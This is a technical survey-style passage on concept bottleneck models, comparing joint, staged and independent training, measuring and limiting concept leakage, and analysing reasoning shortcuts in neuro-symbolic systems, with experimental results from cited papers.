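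In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the joint bird model had nearly twice the concept error of the staged model, whereas Koh and colleagues had found the joint model's error slightly lower. Sinha and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.001, a tenth of the weight in the original bird experiment, which may explain the difference.

Staged training also made concepts harder to erase. The gap was widest on the digits, where attacks succeeded 44% of the time against the staged model, 51% against the hybrid and 67% against the joint model. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training ties concepts to the answer through spurious correlations, which attackers can exploit. But the staged model was the least robust when the attacker tried to disturb all the x-ray concepts at once. Its concept values moved by 1.06 on average, compared with 0.70 for the hybrid and 0.57 for the joint model.

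Training on perturbed images helped much more than changing the training order. Attacks on the hybrid model trained this way succeeded only 23% of the time on birds and 1% on x-rays. But its bird species error was 28% and its concept error was 18%, both higher than for any of the three schemes without perturbed images.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still differ on which training scheme to use. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses joint training to find defects in images because it consistently outperformed independent and staged training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* builds on staged training as a compromise between joint and independent training.

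*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found hardly any difference between joint and staged training in diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. With the original concept list, the joint model was 69% accurate and the staged model 68%. With a longer list, both reached 79%, so for this task the choice of concepts mattered far more than the order of training. The two models also had the same mutual information score, which the study used to check for leakage, and responded almost equally well to corrections. The study concludes that missing concepts, not joint training, caused the leakage.

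Other recent experiments show that joint models can become less accurate when only some of their concepts are corrected. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, the accuracy of joint models that passed on graded concept values dropped sharply partway through a series of corrections, while models with an added penalty on extra information improved steadily. Almudévar and colleagues likewise found that correcting several concepts can increase the error of an ordinary concept bottleneck model. But on a set of animal images where all their models carried little extra information, the different designs responded almost identically to corrections.

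### Concept layers in language models

Freezing may do more harm in language models. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) added concept layers to several text models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models rated restaurant and film reviews using concepts such as food, service and acting, each labeled positive, negative or unknown. Joint training produced better predictions of both the ratings and the concepts than independent or staged training.

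Tan and colleagues attribute the difference from image models to the text models' size and extensive earlier training. Staged training freezes the language model once it has learned the concepts, while joint training lets it use its full capacity for both tasks. They also say joint training makes the concept values "better aligned with the task labels". This alignment helps accuracy, but we would also expect it if the concepts had absorbed information about the answer. However, the jointly trained models became more accurate as the researchers corrected more concepts, which is evidence against severe distortion.

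Concept layers have since grown much larger. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with more than 33,000 concepts, on concepts and text together. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, adding the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Concept predictions also became more accurate with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These experiments compare models with and without a concept layer, so they don't measure the effect of training order.

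Correcting Steerling-8B's errors by changing its concepts has proved difficult. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether the model recognised patient cases that needed urgent care. Of 132 urgent cases written by a physician, it recognised 47 and missed 85. Zeroing the 20 concepts most associated with each type of emergency corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Setting the same concepts to high values typical of successful cases corrected 19 misses and made 24 correct answers wrong. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong.

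If the emergency concepts had worked as their names suggest, raising and suppressing them should have had opposite effects. But Basu and colleagues set the concepts to chosen levels, not to known true values, so this test differs from replacing a wrong "bone spur" value with the right one. The failure is also weak evidence about joint training in particular without a staged version of Steerling-8B for comparison.

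### Rehearsing corrections during joint training

Developers who want the accuracy of joint training can also train for corrections directly. Verghese and colleagues added two terms to the joint objective for a model with five concepts and a side channel. One is the task loss after replacing all five predictions with their true values. It gives f practice with corrected inputs. The other term penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

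max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before)

During training, they sampled sets of already corrected concepts at random and then corrected one more, so the model also practised partial corrections.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a similar form of training on models with side channels. On a version of the bird data with some concepts removed, correcting all the remaining concepts raised accuracy above 90%. The rehearsal mattered most for models with a large side channel, which makes it easy for f to bypass the concepts. Models with a default-sized channel responded to corrections even without rehearsal, though less strongly.

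Rehearsal mainly teaches f to respond properly, and doesn't by itself keep the concepts pure. Verghese and colleagues therefore included an option that blocks the gradient of the second term from reaching the concept predictions directly. The penalty can then change f and the side channel, but training can't reduce it by making g alter the concepts. The ordinary task loss still reaches g, so it can still change the concepts.

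## Why can a frozen concept layer still carry hidden information?

Staged training prevents the task loss from changing the concept predictor g, but the task predictor f can still learn to use side information in g's exact outputs, which can contain a lot of it.

### A staged model that does better than its concepts allow

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this on a synthetic dataset of points on a plane, where each point's two features are its coordinates. The points form three groups of 300, and the three concepts record which group a point belongs to. The task is to predict a yes-or-no label, and the boundary between the two labels cuts through the groups, so knowing a point's group isn't enough to determine its label.

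The researchers trained g to predict the group, froze it, and trained f on g's three output values. For comparison, they trained other networks on the true groups and on the original features.

| What the answer is based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | about 60% |
| The true groups | 74.5% |
| The frozen g's outputs, squeezed to between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| The frozen g's outputs, unbounded | 95.9% |
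| The two original features | 99.3% |

A classifier that sees only a point's group has to give every point in that group the same answer. The network trained on the true groups answered "yes" for two of them and "no" for the third, which was right 74.5% of the time. The frozen g with unbounded outputs put 13% of the test points in the wrong group, yet f reached 95.9% accuracy using those outputs, 21 percentage points more than the network trained on the true groups.

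The extra information is each point's position. Suppose g outputs 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for one point, and 0.8, 0 and 0.2 for another. Both outputs indicate the first group, but one point lies towards the second group and the other towards the third. Because the groups exclude each other, only two of the three outputs can vary freely, which matches the two dimensions of the original data. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted g's outputs, the plot looked like the original data, with the groups and the dividing line only slightly distorted. So f could draw almost the same line as a network trained on the raw features.

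How much hidden information gets through depends partly on technical choices that have nothing to do with the concepts. Squeezing the outputs through a logistic function bent the dividing line more, which made it harder to learn and lowered accuracy by 6 points. The true groups support only 74.5% accuracy, so Mahinpei and colleagues warn against concluding from the small drop, from 99.3% to 95.9%, that the three concepts explain nearly all of the task.

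Their digit experiment works the same way. Two frozen outputs, for "four" and "five", helped the staged model separate odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The "four" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the digit images varied. A predictor that used only this direction could tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

Even meaningless concepts can leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on. They then trained staged models on these labels to separate the odd digits 1 and 7 from the even digits 0 and 6.

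| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from the frozen g's graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A longer list of concepts gives f more numbers to combine, so adding concepts can increase the leak. In the middle column, a hundred meaningless yes-or-no labels still gave 78% accuracy, so good performance from a concept layer isn't evidence that its concepts are relevant.

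### What joint training adds

Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) studied saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an output. As Espinosa Zarlenga summarises their finding, an accurate concept predictor may still rely on features that don't belong to its concept. Margeloiu and colleagues attributed this to joint training, which they said encourages g to encode extra information about the answer, and they suggested training g without the task. The staged results above show that this is not enough. But joint training does make the problem worse, particularly when the concept list omits something useful for the task, because the task loss can then train g to encode it.

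Mahinpei and colleagues deliberately created such a gap by leaving one concept off the list. Their data had three independent concepts, and the task was to predict whether at least two were present, but the list included only the first two. When exactly one of those two is present, the answer depends on the third, which is equally likely to be present or absent. The best possible accuracy from the listed concepts is therefore 75%. A jointly trained model with only two concept values exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or less.

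With λ at 0.1, each of the two values predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75. The values also predicted their own concepts slightly less accurately, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98, compared with more than 0.999 when the list was complete.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a third, unlabelled value to the layer, hoping it would represent the missing concept. It didn't do so reliably. Across repeated runs, its AUROC for the missing concept was 0.4 ± 0.4, and the two labelled values still predicted that concept with AUROCs of almost 0.7. The joint objective doesn't favour putting unlabelled information in the unlabelled value.

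Researchers could still predict every concept from every part of a layer after applying concept whitening, which forces the layer's values to be uncorrelated. This is possible because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other completely. For example, if u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal odds, then u² has zero correlation with u, although u determines it.

### How researchers measure leakage

Comparing an f trained on true concepts with one trained on predicted concepts is a crude test, because the result depends on how well each f happens to train. Mutual information avoids this by measuring what a concept's value reveals, whatever f does with it. Parisini and Chakraborti use it to score two forms of leakage separately. Write Ĉᵢ for the predicted value of concept i, Cᵢ for its true value and Y for the answer. The two scores rest on these differences:

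- **Concepts-task leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y), the information about the answer beyond what the true concept gives.
- **Interconcept leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), the information about another concept j beyond what the true concept gives.

The subtraction is necessary because a true concept legitimately carries some of this information. A narrow joint space predicts a severe grade, and if narrowing and bone spurs often occur together, each is evidence of the other.

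In the earlier toy example, the answer is y = c + 0.5s, where c is the spur and s is the side fact. The answer can be −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so it has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the true c removes 0.5 bits. A value that also reveals s removes all 1.5 bits, and the extra 1 bit is its concepts-task leakage.

Leakage levels off above zero as λ grows. Staged training is the limit of a very large λ, so a staged model should have a leakage score near that floor, usually below that of a joint model with a small λ. Independent training uses the same g as staged training, so any score that depends only on g's output must be the same for both. The two models differ in whether f has learned to use the leaked information, so Espinosa Zarlenga can treat an independent model as a minimal-leakage baseline even though its g may be just as impure.

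The score also doesn't depend on the size of the distortion. In the toy example, a joint model with λ = 1 gives 0.75 or 1.25 for a knee with a spur, depending on s, while a staged model might give 0.95 or 0.97. If nothing else affects the values, both models leak exactly 1 bit. With real data, other variation would obscure the smaller gap first.

The scores predict behaviour under corrections well in ordinary concept models, but f also matters, as the defence of leakage below shows. Estimation is also difficult because some designs, such as concept embedding models, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, and researchers can only approximate the mutual information of such lists. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses synthetic data in which the right answer depends on the true concepts and on a separate leakage term. The size of that term can be set,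 so researchers can check a measure against a known amount of leakage.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to f. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why with a classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't separate them. But a jointly trained g can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs, and f can tell them apart by comparing the two probabilities. That difference disappears when both concepts are passed as "yes".

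In their yes-or-no design, g and f train separately on true labels. The system then draws sets of concept values at the odds that g gives and averages f's answers:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(y | c)

The probabilities still affect the result, but only as weights on f's outputs. If the probability of a spur rises from 0.95 to 0.97, the result moves by 2% of the difference between f's outputs with and without a spur. Training therefore cannot make f treat 0.97 as a code for an older patient.

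Independent training also keeps f from learning such a code, although a nonlinear f may respond unpredictably to the graded values it receives in use. Both remedies lose accuracy when the concept list is short. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The independent model was 47.6% accurate at naming the species, compared with 73.3% for a model that let extra information through.

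Havasi and colleagues attribute the weakness of yes-or-no models to two causes and design a remedy for each. The concepts may not contain all the information the task needs, and g usually predicts each concept separately, which ignores the relations between them.

To carry the missing information, they added a side channel, z, of unlabelled yes-or-no values. During training, f receives the true concepts together with z, so the task loss reaches the encoder only through z and does not directly change the labelled outputs. This is the main difference from Mahinpei and colleagues' spare slot, which was used alongside graded values that the task loss could change. However, the task loss could still alter any layers that the concepts and the side channel share.

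Users can also switch the side channel off. A small extra network guesses z from the concepts alone, and the system then bases its answer only on the named concepts. The same network lets Havasi and colleagues estimate how complete a concept list is:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

This score is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. In the toy example it is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. A score of 1 means that the input has no information about the answer beyond what the concepts already contain.

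For related concepts, g makes its predictions in order, using the earlier ones for each new one. Suppose a blurred photograph could equally well show a furry animal or a scaly one. If g predicted "fur" and "scales" separately, at 50% each, a quarter of the draws would have both and another quarter would have neither. If g draws "fur" first, it can rule out "scales" in the same draw. This requires drawing the concepts one after another, and it makes corrections more complicated to compute, because a correction also has to affect concepts earlier in the order.

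In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, the side channel made yes-or-no models more accurate without harming their concepts or their response to corrections. Models that predicted concepts in order had higher concept accuracy, and higher accuracy after corrections, than models that used graded values. With both changes, yes-or-no models became competitive with leaky ones.

Almudévar and colleagues keep the graded values but penalise everything in them beyond the concept. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add a third term to the joint objective. For concept j, it limits

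I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

which is what the value Zⱼ still reveals about the input to someone who already knows the true concept. The model can't compute this directly, so it uses a stand-in: how far the value lies from a target that depends only on the label. For yes-or-no concepts, the targets are the +3 and −3 mentioned earlier. With the added noise, the penalty equals half the squared distance between the value's average and its target. A correction also becomes well defined, because someone who wants to enter "yes" can enter the target for "yes".

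The penalty reduces leakage but may not remove it. If a value's average differs from its target by 0.5, the penalty is 0.125, which allows at most 0.18 bits of extra information. Across 112 concepts, the total could be as much as 20 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. A long list of concepts therefore needs a strong penalty.

| Remedy | What can still get through | Effect on accuracy |
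|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no values | Small shifts in the odds | In Mahinpei and colleagues' synthetic task, true concepts gave 74.5%, compared with 95.9% for leaky values |
| Independent training | Graded values that f has not learned to decode | With 22 bird concepts, 47.6%, compared with 73.3% for a leaky model |
| Yes-or-no values with a side channel | Anything in the side channel, in a separate place | Recovers much of the loss, according to Havasi and colleagues |
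| Predicting concepts in order | Nothing extra through the values themselves | Improves yes-or-no models |
| Penalty on each concept | A little for each concept, depending on the penalty's strength | In Almudévar and colleagues' shape test, 24.9%, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary concept model |

### Incomplete lists are behind most of the cost

The largest losses in the table come from tasks whose concept lists omit something important. The shape test is the extreme case, since none of its concepts described shape.

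This problem doesn't show up in the usual bird data, because the majority-vote concept labels completely determine the species. Espinosa Zarlenga compared several leaky designs on this full list of concepts and on the list of 22. Correcting concepts made every design more accurate with the full list, but with the short list some designs were hardly affected or got worse. A design that passes the correction test on the usual bird data may therefore fail when the concepts are incomplete.

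A complete list doesn't fully close the gap, because g still makes mistakes about the concepts. Havasi and colleagues' second remedy addresses this part of the loss.

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large accuracy gap between graded and yes-or-no values as a sign that the concepts are irrelevant to the task or too coarse, and asking experts to revise them. If a "tumour grade" value predicts treatment far better than the true grade does, the scan contains useful information that nobody has named. Finding and labelling that information would make the model more accurate and easier to understand, but it takes expert time, and the information may not match any concept people have a word for.

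### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 position paper at the ICML machine learning conference argues that a model with an incomplete concept list needs some way to use the missing information, because people tend to value accuracy over interpretability. On this view, the important questions are where the information sits and how f uses it.

He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation consists of a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves unchanged. R is all the remainders together.

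- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold everything about the answer that the true concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Here the subscript −i means "all the other concepts". What C̄ᵢ adds about the answer matches what the true concept adds, so a correction changes only what it should.

To encourage such leakage, he adds the task loss after every concept has its true value to the training objective. Verghese and colleagues used the same term to rehearse corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that it also promotes sufficiency. If f is flexible enough and corrections affect only C̄, the lowest loss that f can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the answer:

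H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The concepts and answers are fixed, so training can't change the first term on the right and can reduce the loss only by putting more useful information into R. The proof assumes localization, which is much harder to enforce. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization will emerge anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the concept where the correction places it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. His experiments support this hypothesis.

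The main test used the 22 bird concepts. One model, which had 500 extra unlabelled values beside the concepts and was trained with the new term, reached the 73.3% quoted above. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model (AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939) and stayed more accurate overall as he corrected more concepts. It also gave weight to much the same concepts. For each species, he compared the five values with the largest weights in the two models, and an average of 4.3 matched. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the new term, the average was only 2.0.

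These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are weaker evidence that the concepts explain the model's predictions. The comparison of weights covers only the top five, and hundreds of smaller weights on unlabelled values can add up to a large effect. A reader who sees only the 22 concepts can't tell what produces the leaky model's 26-point lead.

In another of his experiments, he trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its internal values with the true concepts during training. The finished network became more accurate when he corrected those values, yet they predicted their concepts with an AUROC of only 0.81. So correcting a network's concept values can improve its accuracy even when the uncorrected values are a poor guide to what is in the image.

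Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful. Experts often explain their own judgements only in part, and a leak-free model with the same short list of concepts can't explain the missing factors either. That is true, but a leak-free model is easier to check. Anyone can recompute its answer from the listed concepts and see exactly why it was wrong, whereas a leaky model's list may be compatible with several answers.

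The defence also doesn't extend to the ordinary frozen concept layer, which has one number for each concept. Leakage is benign only if the design can carry the side information somewhere other than the corrected values, and this layer can't. Correcting a concept erases its side information along with the error, so none is left once every concept is corrected. In Espinosa Zarlenga's results on animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, joint models with one number per concept and the new training term started out more accurate than independent models, but lost accuracy as he corrected their concepts.

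Leakage that survives corrections carries a different risk when inputs are unlike the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied corrections on such inputs and found a weakness in current concept models. The position paper accepts that leakage can severely reduce the benefit of corrections in these cases, and that f may learn shortcuts from it, though it treats shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general. If a hospital buys a new x-ray machine, a radiologist can correct all ten findings, but f still uses the remainder, which comes from an unfamiliar kind of image.

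A model with a separate, well-trained remainder is a reasonable choice on familiar data. But someone who has to justify a grade from the listed findings needs a model that uses only those findings, or at least one whose side channel can be switched off. With Havasi and colleagues' design, the radiologist could compare the grade with and without the side channel. If the two grades differ, the listed findings don't account for the grade.

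## Does freezing the concepts help when rules are learned on top of them?

Freezing helps when the concept layer has first learned from concept labels. It then prevents the concepts and rules from changing together so that both are wrong while the answers stay right. But freezing doesn't determine the rules for combinations of concepts that never appear in training, and the rules can still rely on the concept layer's errors and leaked information.

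Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules. In the designs discussed here, the network reads concepts from the input, and a layer of logic or arithmetic works out the answer. Experts may supply the rules, such as traffic law, or the system may learn them. Developers usually train these systems on final answers alone because concept labels are expensive, according to the overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025). When the rules are given, training passes errors in the answer back through them to adjust the concept layer. This reverses staged training, because the downstream component is fixed and the upstream component learns from it.

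### Wrong concepts that give right answers

Suppose a system that can already add has to learn to read handwritten digits from 0 to 4. It reads each image separately, and its training data contains only two sums, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If it reads a 2 as a, it must read a 3 as 5 − a and a 4 as 6 − a. All three readings stay between 0 and 4 when a is 2, 3 or 4.

| Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Answer for 2 + 3 | Answer for 2 + 4 | Answer for 3 + 4 |
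|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three readings have zero training error, so training doesn't favor the correct one. More images of the same two sums would not help. The two wrong readings are reasoning shortcuts, in which the system gives accurate answers that obey the rules, but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

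The same thing can happen in a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The car can report every pedestrian as a red light and still stop whenever it should. As Marconato and colleagues point out, the error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concept layer in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. The error also undermines formal checks, because an engineer could prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true without proving that it stops for real pedestrians.

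The digit example has several easy fixes. Adding the sum 2 + 2 = 4 forces the system to read 2 correctly, and then the other two digits as well. A concept label for any one of the three digits has the same effect. Requiring the system to redraw each image from its reading rules out the second row of the table, where it reads both 2 and 4 as 3, but not the third row, where it reads each digit as a different number.

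### Learned rules add more freedom

Suppose the system must also learn to add, using a table with one entry for each pair of readings. It can fit the training data whenever it reads 3 and 4 differently, because one entry can then give 5 and another 6. Of the 125 ways to read the three digits, 100 now fit, compared with 3 when the rules are fixed. For example, the system can read 2, 3 and 4 as 0, 1 and 2, and learn that "0 + 1" is 5 and "0 + 2" is 6.

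Some of this freedom is harmless. If every digit has its own symbol and the table uses the symbols consistently, a person can recover the correct system by renaming the symbols. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, therefore accept any solution that differs from the true one only in the names or order of its concepts, if the rules undo the change. They call any other solution that fits the data perfectly a joint reasoning shortcut.

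In their main example, a system must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contains pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. A system can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second reading from the first. This fits all the training data, giving 0 for even sums and 1 for odd ones. But an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which is wrong. Both the digit readings and the subtraction rule are simpler than the ones people intended, which may make them easier to learn.

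### Counting the shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, published in 2023, analysed shortcuts for systems with given rules. Let c be the true concepts, α(c) the concepts that the system reports, and ρ* the correct rules. A way of reading the concepts fits the data if

ρ*(α(c)) = ρ*(c)

for every combination c in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of functions α that satisfy this condition, minus one for the correct reading. Four things therefore control the count: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective, and the range of functions that the network can learn.

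The last of these can greatly affect the number of shortcuts. Suppose the task is to tell whether two bits differ. A network that reads both bits together can swap 00 with 11, or read both as 00, and can do the same with 01 and 10. Sixteen ways of reading the bits give the right answers, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same network reads each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

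When the system also learns its rules, ρ, the condition becomes ρ(α(c)) = ρ*(c), and the count covers pairs of readings and rules. Bortolotti and colleagues estimated both counts for the odd-or-even task, where N sets how many digits the task uses.

| N | Shortcuts with correct rules given | Shortcuts with learned rules | Shortcuts with learned rules, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
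| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

The third column exaggerates the problem. If a system reads every digit as 0 or 1, its table entry for 7 and 8 has no effect, yet the third column counts each possible value of that entry as a separate shortcut. The last column leaves out such differences. By that measure, learning the rules doubles the number of shortcuts at N = 4 and multiplies it by 16 at N = 8. At N = 3, the number only rises from 11 to 12.

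### When only the intended concepts fit

Concepts are identifiable if every system that fits the data perfectly must have the intended ones. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that the concepts and the rules are both identifiable, up to the harmless renaming described above, under four conditions:

1. The input determines the true concepts.
2. The true concepts determine the answer.
3. The system never becomes more confident in an answer by hedging between two sets of concepts that lead to different answers.
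4. No joint shortcut exists among systems that assign one definite reading to each combination of concepts and one definite answer to each reading.

Under the third condition, ruling out the definite shortcuts also rules out mixtures of them, such as a car that reports "pedestrian" half the time and "red light" the other half. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Incomplete concept lists, which caused most of the leakage problems, violate the second condition.

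The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Full digit addition meets it if one network reads each digit separately. When the rules are given, this works because the data includes each digit added to itself, and only a correct reading of d gives 2d. In the odd-or-even task, these pairs don't distinguish correct readings from wrong ones, because every digit added to itself gives an even sum.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study systems whose rules are given, and mainly consider readings that give each digit a different value. They prove that deciding whether a set of rules leaves no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also give an algorithm that finds the shortcuts and repairs the rules by adding constraints.

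A few labels can sometimes achieve the same result. One example uses the digits 0 to 3 and only two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one readings of the digits fit both sums, but labelling one digit from each sum leaves only the correct reading. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts. Even in the worst case, labelling every ambiguous concept is enough.

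### How often systems learn shortcuts

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on three tasks without concept labels. In two, the systems saw handwritten digits and predicted either their sum or whether the sum was odd. The third, Clevr, used computer-generated scenes of two to four objects, classified by logical rules about shape, colour, material and size.

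The table compares DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rules, with a related system that learned them. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers matched the concepts to the true ones as well as possible before scoring them, so harmless renaming did not count as an error.

| Task | Rules | Answers | Concepts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
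| Sum | Given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum | Learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Odd or even | Given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Odd or even | Learned | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Clevr | Given | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Clevr | Learned | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Both systems learned good concepts on the sum task, which has no shortcuts. On the other two tasks, the answers were almost perfect but the concepts were poor. Learning the rules made the concepts much worse on the odd-or-even task but barely changed them on Clevr, where they were already bad.

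On the odd-or-even task, the system that learned its rules read 22% of digits correctly. It probably learned something close to reducing the ten digits to two symbols, one for odd and one for even, because a system that did this would read about 20% correctly.

These tasks are small, and the researchers chose them partly because two of them allow shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues list many other benchmarks on which systems learned shortcuts under ordinary training, but they say it is hard to estimate how often this happens in real applications.

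Bortolotti and colleagues also tried freezing the rules instead of the concepts. They trained one system to learn concepts and rules together, froze it, and then trained further concept layers using its rules. On the odd-or-even task, the concept score was 0.30, better than the 0.07 in the table, but the rules scored only 0.36. Freezing rules that are already wrong forces each new concept layer to fit them.

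### What concept labels change

When people label the concepts, staged training doesn't have to infer them from answers. If the concept layer learns them well, freezing it stops rule learning from changing what "3" means. Without labels, staged training can't ensure that "3" has the right meaning, because freezing a concept layer that has learned a shortcut preserves the shortcut.

Partial labels may not be enough either. On the biased odd-or-even data, where no even digit came before an odd one, Bortolotti and colleagues gave a concept bottleneck model labels for two of the ten digits, and its concept score was still only 0.07. Labels for 3 and 4, for example, would let a system read every odd digit as 3 and every even digit as 4. A single label fixes all the readings in the addition example because the sums restrict how the digits can be read relative to each other, but odd-or-even answers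 restrict this only loosely.

Even complete labels don't determine the rules' output for combinations that never occur in training. Suppose a frozen concept layer identifies 2, 3 and 4 perfectly, and the rule learner is trained on the original two sums. "Add the digits" fits both, but so does "add 2 to the second digit", which gives 6 instead of 7 for 3 + 4.

The same problem appeared when Bortolotti and colleagues tested models trained on the biased data with the missing even–odd pairs. Some models also received examples of the rule itself, which paired true digits with the correct answer.

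| Concept labels | Rule examples | Answers on familiar kinds of pairs | Answers on even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Neither rule examples nor concept labels were enough by themselves. Rule examples made no difference without concept labels, because a rule that is correct for the true digits doesn't help a system that misreads them. Concept labels alone helped, but the rules still failed on pairs they had never covered.

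The models with concept labels first learned the concepts alone and then learned the concepts and rules together, so this experiment didn't test a frozen concept layer. Freezing would probably not have closed the gap, though, since the rule learner would still have had no even–odd pairs to train on.

The same gap appears when two concepts always occur together. If every bird with black wings in the training data also has a black tail, a rule can use either concept, even if both concepts are accurate. Freezing the concepts can't identify which one the rule should use, but training data that covers more combinations of concepts or expert knowledge of the rules can.

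Other remedies did little in these experiments. Bortolotti and colleagues tried requiring the model to redraw its inputs, encouraging it to use all its concept values, and training it to give the same reading for altered copies of an image. Only the last clearly helped, because it kept different digits from merging into one concept, but it didn't make the concepts or rules more accurate. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, had already discussed the limits of redrawing inputs and of concept labels.

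### Rules that fit errors and leakage

A rule learner trained on a frozen layer's output can also turn the layer's mistakes into rules. Suppose the layer labels some 4s as 9s. The rule learner then receives "2 and 9" with the answer 6. If these cases outnumber real pairs of 2 and 9, the best rule on the training data is 2 + 9 = 6. This rule improves accuracy by compensating for the layer's errors, but it is false as arithmetic and will fail if someone fixes the layer. Learning the rules from true concept values avoids this, but the rules are then applied to imperfect values that differ from those they were learned from.

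Leakage is harder to spot because every concept may be correct when rounded to yes or no. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, devised a way to find the rules that depend on it. A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each path through it ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the concept layer on concept labels, and separately train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. This tree can't use leakage.
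2. At each leaf, take the training examples that end there and replace the concepts used on that path with the frozen concept layer's probabilities. Then try to grow the tree further.
3. Join any new branches to the original tree and mark them as dependent on leakage.

Both trees must keep the same minimum number of examples in each leaf. Otherwise the second tree might grow simply because it could make smaller groups. Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure a new branch's leakage by how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer:

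leakage ≈ H(y) − [(n₁/n) H(y₁) + (n₂/n) H(y₂)]

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer among the n examples at the leaf. The new branch splits them into groups of n₁ and n₂ examples, with uncertainties H(y₁) and H(y₂).

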